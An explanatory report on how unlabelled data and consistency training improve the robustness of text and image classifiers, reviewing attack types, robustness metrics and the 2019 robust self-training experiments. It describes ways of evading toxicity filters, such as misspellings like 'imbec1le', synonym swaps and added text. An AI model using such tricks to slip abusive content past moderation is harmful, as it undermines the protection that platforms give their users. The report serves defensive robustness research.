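# Unlabelled data in the fine-tuning of language classifiers: its effect on robustness and the curation it requires

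## Language classifiers, adversarial text and the uses of unlabelled data

Language classifiers are models that assign a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use them to separate spam from ordinary mail, and online platforms use them to find abusive comments. Developers usually build them by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further for a particular task. The examples used for fine-tuning normally have labels, which are the categories people judged correct. The resulting classifier can be very accurate on text that resembles its training examples and still fail when someone changes a word or a few letters. Labelling takes time and money while raw text is plentiful, so researchers have tried adding unlabelled text to the training data in the hope of making classifiers harder to fool.

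### How fine-tuning produces a classifier

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) trained several filters to sort comments into toxic and harmless. One started from DistilBERT, a compact language model that had learned mainly by predicting hidden words in ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on Jigsaw, a collection of labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, such as "Because Sword is an imbecile!"

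The model splits the comment into words and parts of words, represents each as a list of numbers, and recombines the lists over several layers so that each comes to reflect its neighbours. A small layer added for the task then produces one score per category, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(toxic | x) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Here x is the comment, s₁ the score for toxic and s₂ the score for harmless. If the scores are 2 and −1, for example, the model gives the comment a 95% probability of being toxic. The loss on a labelled comment is −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label. In this example, the loss is about 0.05 if the correct label is toxic and about 3 if it is harmless. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss over all the labelled comments.

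### What an attack on text looks like

Zhu and colleagues ran existing attack programs against their filters. In one case, a program replaced "imbecile" with "knucklehead" and the filter labelled the comment harmless, though a person would still read it as an insult. The altered comment is an adversarial input, a text altered or written to make a classifier err although its correct label is clear to a person.

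Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort attacks by the unit of text they alter. A word-level attack might swap in a synonym. A character-level attack might change "imbecile" to "imbec1le" or add full stops and spaces, which were once enough to lower the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's comment-rating service. A sentence-level attack can rewrite the whole comment ("An imbecile, that's Sword") or leave the insult unchanged and add irrelevant text next to it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, assembled attacks of all these kinds on standard English-language tasks. The text they added included random web addresses and tautologies such as "and true is true".

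People can write adversarial text without a program. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes how users of the gaming platform change their wording to get past its chat filter.

### Why the correct label may change

An attacker on an image classifier can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, and limiting that amount almost guarantees that the correct label stays the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that such invisible changes have no clear counterpart in text, because a reader can always see that the words are different. Attack programs use substitute limits instead, such as a minimum similarity between the numerical representations of the old word and the new one.

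Substitute words in adversarial text often fail to preserve the original meaning. One program in the *TaeBench* experiments turned the "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into "capable geeks", so a filter that labels the new comment harmless is correct. In a film review that Morris and colleagues examined, "riveting" became "baffling" and a romantic "ride" became a "motorbike". Words with several senses can also be replaced according to the wrong one. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives the example of "isis shooting", which became "isis filming".

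In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested how often nine word-substitution attacks change the label people give a review. The 378 participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and to 88.78% of untouched ones. Because people disagree with some labels even when the text is untouched, the gap of 17 points is a fairer estimate of the attacks' effect than the full 28% of mismatches. The attacks differed a good deal. For two of them agreement was 55.4%, little better than guessing between positive and negative, while four others did not lower agreement by a statistically detectable amount.

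Wang and colleagues give a much higher figure, describing around 90% of automatically generated attacks as invalid or ambiguous. But their count includes texts they discarded because the attack failed to fool other models or changed too many words, so it is not an estimate of how often attacks change a text's meaning.

An attack that destroys a text's meaning makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on TextFooler, a well-known synonym attack, until human judges agreed that the meaning survived. Its success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and the fall was at least 71 percentage points on each of the five datasets they tried. Some of the fall must have occurred because the stricter limits also excluded valid attacks, but the original rates were clearly a poor guide to how easily an attack that preserves meaning can cause a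 misclassification.

### Attacks and distribution shift

A filter can also fail without an attacker. One trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages may misclassify game chat, because the chat contains slang, abbreviations and topics that were rare or absent in training. A difference between training text and later text that no attacker designed is called a distribution shift.

Adversarial text and naturally shifted text differ in origin but may look the same. "Imbec1le" starts out as a way to evade the filter, but if the spelling catches on, people will use it without thinking about moderation. The distinction still matters when interpreting experiments. Shifted text is a sample of what people happen to write, whereas an attacker searches for texts the classifier gets wrong. Good results on shifted text are therefore weak evidence about performance on adversarial text.

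### Three measures of robustness

Adversarial accuracy is the share of adversarial inputs in a test that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that an attack turns into errors. The relative drop compares accuracy before and after:

relative drop = (ordinary accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

Suppose a comment filter labels 180 of 200 comments correctly, an ordinary accuracy of 90%. An attacker then alters every comment once without changing its correct label. The filter now mislabels 63 of the 180 comments it had labelled correctly, so the attack success rate is 63/180, or 35%. It also correctly labels 3 of the 20 comments it had got wrong. That makes 117 + 3 = 120 correct labels out of 200, an adversarial accuracy of 60%. Accuracy has fallen by 30 percentage points from 90%, a relative drop of 30/90, or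 33%.

A weaker filter might label only 120 of the 200 comments correctly. If the attack breaks 30 of those correct predictions and happens to correct 12 of the wrong ones, 102 would be correct. A third filter, which filters nothing, labels every comment harmless.

| Invented filter | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 60% | 35% | 33% |
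| Weak | 60% | 51% | 25% | 15% |
| Labels everything harmless | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The useless filter gets a perfect score on attack success rate and relative drop, and the weak filter scores better than the strong one, even though the strong filter correctly labels more of the attacked comments than either. The same pattern appears in real experiments. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports a relative drop of 23.1% for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 66.2%, and 35.3% for one with an ordinary accuracy of 91.7%. The second model was still the more accurate under attack, so a relative drop means little without the accuracies before and under attack.

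The attack success rate and the relative drop differ because of the accidental repairs. If an attacker may also leave a text unchanged, an original error stays an error, so nothing is repaired and the two measures coincide. With the strong filter, there would then be 117 correct answers out of 200, giving an adversarial accuracy of 58.5% and a relative drop of exactly 35%. In tests that allow repairs, the gap can be wide. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent language models as moderators of Chinese comments with visually disguised characters. Accuracy fell by only 5.0 percentage points, but the models lost 24.3% of the decisions they had made correctly on the undisguised text. Many wrong decisions must therefore have become right, a sign of instability that the accuracy figures hide.

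Studies also define attack success rate differently. Zhu and colleagues divide successful attacks by all attacks, including those on comments that the filter would have got wrong anyway. By that method, the strong filter's rate would be 80/200, or 40%. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which tests compressed language models, uses the difference between the two accuracies, which is 30 points in the example.

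### Fixed tests and attacks aimed at the model

All three measures depend on where the attacks come from. A fixed test uses the same altered texts for every classifier, which makes scores comparable. *Adversarial GLUE*, the standard example, generated most of its word-level attacks against versions of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and kept those that fooled all the versions. It then showed each remaining text to five annotators and kept it only if at least four chose the original label, which makes the labels trustworthy. But a classifier whose weaknesses differ from those of BERT and RoBERTa may score well simply because nobody searched for them.

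The alternative is to attack the model under test. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides such an attack into four parts. A transformation proposes changes, such as synonyms for a word. Constraints reject changes that stray too far from the original. A goal function checks whether the model now errs, and a search method uses the model's outputs to choose the next change to try. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human participants who could query a classifier flipped its prediction in about half of cases, with 10.9 queries on average, whereas some attack programs need thousands.

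A targeted search is a harsher test, but its result depends heavily on the program used. In the *TextAttack* experiments, a simple sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 77.30% to 59.01% under one misspelling attack and to 2.23% under TextFooler, whose substitutions often altered the meaning. Resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found poor transfer between defences against altered words and defences against inserted content, although the models it tested ranked or scored texts rather than classifying them.

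The strictest standard counts a prediction as correct only if the classifier is right on every permitted variant of the text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word of a film review to be replaced by one of a few similar words. A typical review then had about 10³¹ variants, too many to check. A search may overstate accuracy because it can miss a variant that the classifier gets wrong. Jia and colleagues instead calculated an upper bound on the loss over all the variants at once. Accuracy calculated from this bound cannot be an overestimate. Training to lower the bound gave an adversarial accuracy of 75%, against 8% after normal training.

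### How unlabelled text enters training

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on attacks. After Zhu and colleagues added altered toxic comments to the training data of their DistilBERT filter, it missed 14.58% of such comments in a test, down from 74.99%. But it also wrongly flagged 75.05% of a set of altered harmless comments, up from 56.38%. Every altered comment in the training data also needed a label that was still correct after the alteration.

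Unlabelled text can show a classifier more of the language in other ways. Below, u stands for an unlabelled comment, such as "Sword is a total knucklehead".

**Pseudo-labels.** A model that has already learned from labelled comments, often called the teacher, assigns u its most probable category, ŷ. Training then treats that pseudo-label as if a person had supplied it:

loss = −log p(ŷ | u)

If the teacher labels the text "toxic", the new filter learns that "knucklehead" can be an insult, but if the teacher has the same weakness that the attack exploited and labels the text "harmless", the new filter learns the mistake. The method is called self-training when the labels come from an earlier version of the same model or from a teacher model, often over several rounds.

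**Consistency.** The training program makes an altered copy of the comment, u′, and penalises the model for treating the two differently:

loss = KL( p(· | u) ‖ p(· | u′) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If the filter gives one wording a 95% probability of being toxic and another 31%, the loss is about 0.93. Calculating it doesn't require the correct label. Image researchers used this in 2019 by dividing a classifier's error under attack into ordinary error, which requires labels, and instability, which doesn't. A filter that labels everything harmless would have a consistency loss of zero, however, so training must combine this loss with the ordinary one on labelled comments. The alteration must also preserve the meaning. A program that pairs "incompetent idiots" with "capable geeks" teaches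 the filter to ignore the difference between toxic and harmless comments.

**Continued pre-training.** Before fine-tuning, the model goes on with its original exercise of predicting hidden words, now on comments from the platform it will moderate:

loss = −Σ log p(hidden word | the rest of u)

The sum runs over the hidden words. With "knucklehead" hidden, the model has to predict what sort of word follows "Sword is a total", and may learn similar representations for "knucklehead" and "imbecile". This stage does not use the labels toxic and harmless, so any gain in robustness has to come indirectly, through better representations that the later fine-tuning can use.

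### Annotation and curation

None of these methods requires anyone to read "Sword is a total knucklehead" and mark it as toxic. Deciding the correct label for each text is called annotation. But somebody still has to assemble the unlabelled pool, the texts without task labels that the method uses. Nookala and colleagues, who tested a pseudo-label method among others, noted that using unlabelled data "requires curation, albeit no annotation".

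Curation means finding, filtering, balancing, de-duplicating and screening texts before training, whether or not anyone labels them. For the comment filter, someone must find comments that resemble those on the platform, remove advertisements and repeated posts, and check that nobody has planted text to corrupt the training. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments is difficult without labels. If one raw comment in a hundred is toxic, a pool of 10,000 contains about a hundred toxic comments, and selecting more means relying on a model to guess which comments are toxic.

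The cleaning of *TaeBench* gives an idea of the scale of curation, although its material was machine-made attacks and not an ordinary pool of comments. Zhu and colleagues began with 936,742 altered texts. Removing exact duplicates reduced these to 475,248, a grammar check to 425,048, and a filter for unnatural wording to 401,782. A final filter removed texts that no longer seemed toxic, leaving 264,672. In samples that people checked, the share of toxic texts rose from 88.53% to 94.17%, with nearly all of the increase at the last step. The last two filters used classifiers, each trained on roughly 3,000 human judgements, so the team still needed some annotation but avoided labelling hundreds of thousands of texts.

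Cleaning the texts brought only a small benefit for robustness. The DistilBERT filter missed 14.58% of altered toxic comments when trained on the cleaned set, and 16.55% when trained on an equal number of uncleaned texts. A second filter, detoxify, did marginally better with the uncleaned texts, missing 22.92% against 23.25%. However, nearly nine-tenths of the uncleaned texts were already toxic, so they suited the training much better than comments taken straight from a forum would.

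## The 2019 image experiments and the theory behind them

Some of the clearest early evidence that unlabelled data can make a classifier harder to fool came from image recognition, where several groups arrived at the idea independently in 2019. Their standard test was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as frog and deer, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could usually change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

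### Why robustness seemed to need more labels

The best defence at the time was adversarial training, or training on inputs altered, within a set limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible. It worked much better on the training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a network this way on all 50,000 labelled images. Its adversarial accuracy was 96.71% on the training images and 49.99% on the test images, a gap of 47 percentage points, compared with 15 for ordinary accuracy.

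The usual remedy for such overfitting is more training examples. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave theoretical support for this in 2018 by proving that, in a simple statistical model, a robust classifier needs far more examples than an accurate one. Their examples all had labels, so robustness seemed to require much more labelled data.

### Dividing the error under attack

The argument that the extra examples need no labels starts from a short piece of logic. Let f(x) be the class a model assigns to an input x, y the correct class and x′ an altered version of x. If the model gets x′ wrong, then either it was already wrong on x or its prediction changed. Otherwise f(x′) = f(x) = y, and the model would be right. Averaging over all inputs, and letting the attacker choose the worst permitted x′ for each, gives

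error under attack ≤ ordinary error + instability

where instability is the share of inputs for which some permitted alteration changes the prediction. Measuring it requires only the model's own outputs.

The invented comment filter from the previous section shows why the sign is ≤ and not =. The filter mislabelled 20 of 200 comments, and the attack changed its prediction on 66, breaking 63 correct predictions and correcting 3 wrong ones. The two parts add up to 86/200, or 43%. If the attacker may also leave a comment alone, the true error under attack is 83/200, or 41.5%. The sum is higher because it counts the three corrected comments twice. Counting only the changes that break a correct prediction would make the two sides equal, but that requires labels, so the slightly looser bound counts every change instead.

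Zhai and colleagues proved a version of this for any set of permitted alterations. Their theorem also replaces the ordinary error with the error on the labelled training examples plus an allowance for overfitting. The theorem doesn't give the number of unlabelled inputs needed to make a model stable on new inputs.

In practice, instability accounted for most of the error under attack. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 87% ordinary accuracy and 46% accuracy under attack. Of its 54 points of error under attack, 13 were ordinary mistakes and 41 came from predictions that the attack changed.

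### A worked example with Gaussian data

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used Schmidt's statistical model to calculate how many labels unlabelled data can replace. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. An input equals yμ plus noise, where μ is a fixed list that the learner doesn't know. The noise is normally distributed and independent across coordinates, with standard deviation σ. An attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε, which is at most ½.

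The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign. The learner sets the weights by averaging the labelled examples:

θ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

Carmon and colleagues set the squared length of μ to d and σ² to √(n₀d), and assume that √(d/n₀) is much larger than 1/ε². Under these conditions n₀ labelled examples bring the ordinary error down to a third or less, while low error under attack takes roughly

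n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀)

examples. With n₀ = 100, d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.5, that is 100 × 0.25 × 100 = 2,500, ignoring constants.

The figure of 2,500 illustrates how the requirement grows and is not a proven minimum. With constants included, the theorem guarantees that 10,000 labelled examples are sufficient, four times as many. The number below which every learning method must fail is only about 23 here, because the formula for that bound divides by 8 log d.

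The formula for the classifier's error shows the gap more directly. If every coordinate of μ is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 100, so each coordinate contains almost no information by itself.

| Labelled examples | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 2,500 | under 0.001% | 32% |
| 10,000 | under 0.001% | 0.2% |

After 100 examples, a typical weight is 1 plus noise of about 10. Ordinary predictions are still fairly good, because over a million coordinates the noise largely cancels and the signal adds up. But the attacker shifts each coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the shifts all push the total the same way, and large noisy weights make them more damaging.

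Self-training reduces the noise without more labels. The classifier trained on 100 labelled examples assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled inputs, and the learner averages those inputs as before. With 16% of the pseudo-labels wrong, the average is about (0.84 − 0.16)μ = 0.68μ, plus noise. The wrong labels shrink the μ term but don't change its direction, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on direction. Adding more unlabelled inputs then reduces the noise. Carmon and colleagues prove that the original 100 labels are enough if the unlabelled pool is large. Their guarantee includes a constant of 288, so in this example it requires a pool of 720,000 inputs.

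In versions with less noise, a single label is enough. Zhai and colleagues find the direction in which the unlabelled points are most spread out, which runs from one class to the other, and use one labelled point to tell which class is at which end.

These results rest on generous assumptions: that the data form two tidy clusters, that a simple rule exists that is both accurate and robust, and that the unlabelled inputs come from the same clusters as the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues relaxed the last assumption by letting only a share α of the unlabelled pool belong to the clusters, with the rest pure noise. Self-training still works, but the pool must grow by a factor of 1/α², so it must be four times as large if half the inputs are relevant and a hundred times as large if a tenth are.

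### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for neural networks, called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. On CIFAR-10 theirs reached an accuracy of 96.0%.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to each unlabelled image. They had 500,000.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets of images with a loss that penalises wrong answers and unstable ones.

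The loss in the last step is

loss = −log p(y | x) + 6 · max KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) )

where y is the label or pseudo-label and the maximum runs over all permitted alterations x′. The program can't check them all, so it approximates the worst one in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the divergence. Half of every training batch consists of labelled images, which gives each of them ten times the weight of an unlabelled one.

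TRADES applies the same kind of loss to labelled images alone, so it is the natural comparison for robust self-training. Under the strongest attack that Carmon and colleagues tried on each model, adversarial accuracy rose from 55.4% with TRADES to 62.5% with robust self-training. Ordinary accuracy rose too, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The TRADES network was slightly larger, but when Carmon and colleagues retrained it at the size of their own, its adversarial accuracy was only 54.1%, so network size doesn't explain the gain.

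Several variations help explain the improvement. Ordinary self-training on the same 500,000 images gave an ordinary accuracy of 96.4% but an adversarial accuracy of 0%, so the additional images gave no protection against attack unless training also penalised instability. Penalising instability on the unlabelled images without pseudo-labels gave an adversarial accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 62.5% when pseudo-labels were used. Two popular ways of generating extra variants of the labelled images reached at most 51.2%.

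Carmon and colleagues also tested a version that trains with random noise and gives a guarantee against every change up to a given size, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of attack program. For changes of up to 2 on the 255-point scale, the unlabelled images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

The Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) allowed a direct test of how much true labels matter, because all its images are labelled. It has about 73,000 core training images of digits and 531,000 easier extra ones. Training on the core images alone gave an adversarial accuracy of 75.3%. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. Nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves, though this was a favourable case because the first classifier had mislabelled only 1.6% of the extra images.

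### Unsupervised Adversarial Training

Uesato and colleagues called their method Unsupervised Adversarial Training and tried two forms of it. With fixed targets, the procedure is almost the same as robust self-training. An ordinary classifier assigns pseudo-labels, and a new model learns to give those labels even to the worst altered version of each image:

loss = max −log p(ŷ | x′)

With online targets, the model's current prediction on the unaltered image replaces the pseudo-label, and the loss is the divergence between that prediction and the one on the altered image. The program has to treat the target as a constant during each update. When it didn't, the model learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images, which made its predictions stable but useless for classification. The most successful version, UAT++, combined the two losses.

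To compare labelled and unlabelled images, Uesato and colleagues hid most of the labels in each dataset.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels only (4,000 and 1,000) | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Few labels plus unlabelled images (32,000 and 60,000) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all labelled | 55.5% | 86.2% |

These adversarial accuracies mean that the unlabelled images produced 94% of the improvement that labelled ones would have produced on CIFAR-10, and 91% on SVHN. These shares are still high, but they are lower than the figure of more than 97% reported for both datasets by Uesato and colleagues, who divided the final accuracies (54.1/55.5, for example) rather than the improvements.

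Zhai and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got much smaller gains. With 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, adding the remaining images without labels raised adversarial accuracy from 30.54% to 33.54%. With 10,000 labels, it rose from 37.48% to 42.48%. Their method used the model's current predictions as targets, so the targets changed during training. In the other two studies, changing targets did worse on CIFAR-10 than pseudo-labels fixed in advance. This may explain part of the difference in gains, although the networks and settings also differed.

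Robustness depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. When Zhai and colleagues searched for alterations in one step instead of seven, ordinary accuracy improved, but adversarial accuracy with 10,000 labels fell to 2.27%.

Uesato and colleagues then kept all the CIFAR-10 labels and added 200,000 unlabelled images from outside the dataset. They reported a gain of about 4 points over TRADES under MultiTargeted, an attack that tries to push each image towards every wrong class. However, their network had 106 layers and the TRADES network had 34. At equal depth the gain was 5.07 points under a weaker attack and 0.77 under MultiTargeted. They did not report results for a deeper TRADES network, which would have separated the effect of depth from that of the unlabelled images. The result on CIFAR-10 with all its labels is therefore less secure than the results with few labels.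 Carmon and colleagues' gain of 7 points might also shrink under MultiTargeted, which they did not use.

### How the extra images were chosen

Both teams took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection made by entering tens of thousands of search terms into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection. Few of the other images show any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the search terms are unreliable for finding those that do.

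To find suitable images, Carmon and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 images and a million random images whose search terms didn't appear in CIFAR-10, which formed an eleventh class. It distinguished the two sources with 93.8% accuracy. The team removed everything that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image, leaving 65.8 million candidates, and took the 50,000 that the classifier most confidently assigned to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The final pool was less than 1% of the candidates. Many of its "frogs" and "deer" were something else, but the team estimated that 90–95% of the pool was relevant.

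They also measured the effect of omitting such filtering by replacing part of the pool with random images. When the whole pool was random, adversarial training gained almost nothing, and the version that trains with noise did worse than with no additional images. Both versions still improved noticeably when half the pool was relevant, and when about 80% was, they did nearly as well as with a fully filtered pool.

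Uesato and colleagues call their source of 80 million images "uncurated" and conclude that the method works on uncurated data. No person had filtered the source, but the team filtered it in several steps before training. They first kept only images whose search terms matched a CIFAR-10 class or one of its subtypes, which left about 2 million. They removed near-duplicates of test images and checked samples by eye. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 then scored the remaining images, and the team took the highest-scoring ones in each class. In the largest pool, some classes had too few suitable images, so the team repeated some images to keep the classes balanced.

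This selection was curation in every sense used in this report, except that nobody checked the images individually. It also depended on labels, because the classifiers that selected the images were trained on the labelled CIFAR-10 training set. This weakens some of the results with few labels. Carmon and colleagues found that 8,000 labels plus their pool matched the best earlier method with 50,000, but they acknowledge that all 50,000 labels were used to choose the pool.

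The way unlabelled images were selected had a large effect on accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues enlarged their pool from 200,000 to 500,000 images, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell from 53.35% to 48.99%, below the 52.58% that TRADES reached with no unlabelled images. They attribute the drop to the larger pool's greater share of unsuitable images. An earlier version of their experiment had removed only exact duplicates of test images, and its adversarial accuracies were 0.5 to 2 points higher. Checking only for exact duplicates could thus have produced an apparent gain as large as the real gain from unlabelled images in networks of equal depth.

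Even filtered images were less effective than images from the original dataset. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabelled images, adversarial accuracy was 54.1% when the unlabelled images came from CIFAR-10 and 48.6% when they came from the filtered pool.

### How accurate the pseudo-labels must be

Uesato and colleagues tested their fixed-target method with deliberately poor pseudo-labels. When they replaced labels at random, adversarial accuracy fell by less than 10 points even with half of them wrong. They then used weaker classifiers to assign the labels, so the errors followed a pattern. Accuracy changed little between error rates of 7% and 23%, and at 48% the model still beat those trained on labelled images alone by 6.3 points. Their explanation is that a mislabelled image can still teach the model to keep its prediction stable.

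In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) began with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, and their first classifier assigned about 73% and 82% of pseudo-labels correctly. They then trained two networks to agree on the unlabelled images. Each network also learned from attacks on the other, which kept the two from becoming identical. This raised the share of correct pseudo-labels to 80–90% on CIFAR-10 and 89–92% on SVHN, and adversarial accuracy improved clearly on both datasets.

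The two findings are compatible, because poor pseudo-labels can be better than no unlabelled data and still fall well short of the possible gain. The 27% error rate that Zhang and colleagues started with on CIFAR-10 is also just above the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw little effect.

A stronger theoretical guarantee requires much better labels. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) starts with a learning method whose classifiers are accurate but robust on only a small share β of inputs. The paper's algorithm trains one classifier, collects inputs on which that classifier isn't robust, trains another on those, and repeats. The finished system tries the classifiers in order on each input until one can give a reliable prediction. After the first round, all the training data can be pseudo-labelled.

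If each classifier is robust on 10% of the inputs it was trained for and the target is an error under attack of 10%, the theorem requires about 30 rounds and a pseudo-labeller that is wrong on no more than 0.25% of ordinary inputs. Carmon and colleagues' classifier for CIFAR-10 was wrong on 4%, which is 16 times the limit. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the classifiers used in the experiments were far from meeting it.

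### Reducing the unlabelled pool

Later work on images used much larger pools, often of generated images. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) cites one method that reached about 65% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 million generated images. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang asked how many of the additional images a model needs.

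Their best selection method groups the images by the network's internal representation of them and uses the groups to find the region where the model is least certain of the correct class. It favours images from that region and mixes in others to avoid overfitting to difficult cases. With a fifth to a tenth of the unlabelled data, adversarial accuracy was nearly the same as with the full pool, and total running time fell by a factor of three to four.

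This reduces training time more than curation work. Someone must still assemble a relevant pool for the program to select from, unless a generator produces the chosen kind of image directly. Carmon and colleagues took the images their classifier was most confident about, because those were the most likely to be relevant. Ghosh and colleagues instead prefer uncertain ones, which give the model more information about the boundary between classes but are also more likely to have the wrong pseudo-label. Applied to an unfiltered pool, their method could favour images that belong to none of the classes.

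### What carries over to text

The division of the error holds for any set of alterations, so it also applies to text. The guarantee from Blum and colleagues is equally general and would cover a finite list of word substitutions, but it requires that no permitted alteration changes the correct label. Word substitutions, unlike tiny pixel changes, often break this condition.

The search for the worst alteration is also harder for text. An image program can move every pixel a little in whichever direction raises the loss. A word such as "imbecile" can't be changed by a small amount, so a text program has to try substitutes or alter the numerical representations of words instead. Training with a poor search may produce almost no robustness, as happened with Zhai and colleagues' one-step training.

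The Gaussian calculation transfers least well to text. Its large gap between ordinary and robust learning comes from an attacker who shifts a million coordinates at once, whereas an attacker on text typically changes a few words. The calculation makes it plausible that unlabelled examples can replace labelled ones, but we can't use it to predict how many unlabelled examples a comment filter would need.

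Language classifiers also differ from Carmon and colleagues' networks in what they have learned before a pool is added. Those networks learned from CIFAR-10 and the selected images alone, so the pool increased their training data tenfold. A language classifier such as the DistilBERT filter has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text before fine-tuning begins. It may therefore already have some of the benefit of a pool, in which case adding one would help less. But pre-training by predicting hidden words does not penalise instability under attack, and in the image experiments unlabelled data without such a penalty gave no robustness. Only experiments that add a pool to a pre-trained language model can show which effect is larger.

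Pseudo-labels are a further concern. The best image results relied on a first classifier that was trained on tens of thousands of labels and was right about 96% of the time. Methods such as iPET, which Nookala and colleagues tested on text, start with very few labels and may be closer to the conditions in which Zhang and colleagues found pseudo-labels to be the bottleneck.

The pattern of the errors may matter more than their number. In the Gaussian model, wrong pseudo-labels do little harm because they are almost unrelated to the noise that the averaging has to remove. They also did little harm in the image experiments, since the pools consisted of ordinary photographs that nobody had altered to deceive a classifier. But a pool of comments from a moderated platform will contain evasions such as "imbec1le", and if the existing filter assigns the pseudo-labels, its mistakes will be concentrated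 on those texts.

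## Virtual adversarial training on word embeddings

Consistency training is an alternative that needs no pseudo-labels. Three years before the image experiments, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied a form of it, called virtual adversarial training, to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. It made their classifiers more accurate. Later surveys list it as a defence against attacks, although Miyato and colleagues had said it wasn't one.

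### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, can. A program can therefore calculate which small change to the embeddings would most affect the prediction.

This gives the model a way to cheat. If the program may move the embeddings by a fixed distance, the model can learn embeddings ten times as large, and the same movement then matters a tenth as much. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising every embedding v:

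v̄ = (v − E(v)) / √Var(v)

The mean E(v) and the variance Var(v) are calculated over the whole vocabulary, with more weight given to common words. Normalisation alone did not improve the classifier, whose error on film reviews was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

### The algorithm

Let s be the normalised embeddings of a text, joined into one long list. At each training step, the program does the following:

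1. It runs the model on s and records the predicted probabilities, p(· | s).
2. It adds a small random list d to the embeddings and predicts again.
3. It calculates the KL divergence between the two predictions, and the gradient g of that divergence with respect to the perturbed embeddings.
4. It scales the gradient to a chosen length ε, which gives the perturbation r = ε g / ‖g‖.
5. It adds r to the original embeddings and penalises the change in the prediction.

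The full loss is

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(y | s) + (1/N′) Σ KL( p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) )

where the first sum runs over the N labelled texts and the second over all N′ texts, labelled or not. The program treats p(· | s) in the second sum as a constant, the same precaution that Uesato and colleagues later found necessary with images.

Step 2 needs random noise because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when the two texts are identical, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. For a small perturbation r, the divergence is roughly ½ rᵀHr, where the matrix H describes how sensitive the prediction is to movement in each direction, and the gradient at d is roughly Hd. Suppose there were only two directions, with sensitivities 9 and 1, and the noise was (0.1, 0.1). The gradient would be (0.9, 0.1), which points almost entirely in the more sensitive direction. A perturbation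 of length 1 would produce a divergence of 2.5 along the original noise and 4.45 along the gradient, where the maximum is 4.5.

None of the five steps uses the correct category y, so the program can apply them to any text. Miyato and colleagues also tested a version that needs labels, which they call adversarial training. It moves the embeddings in the direction that most lowers the probability of the correct category.

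The previous section divided error under attack into instability and ordinary mistakes, and the penalty reduces only the instability. If a filter classifies "Sword is a total knucklehead" as harmless, the penalty trains it to keep that classification when the embeddings change slightly. Only the labelled comments can correct the mistake.

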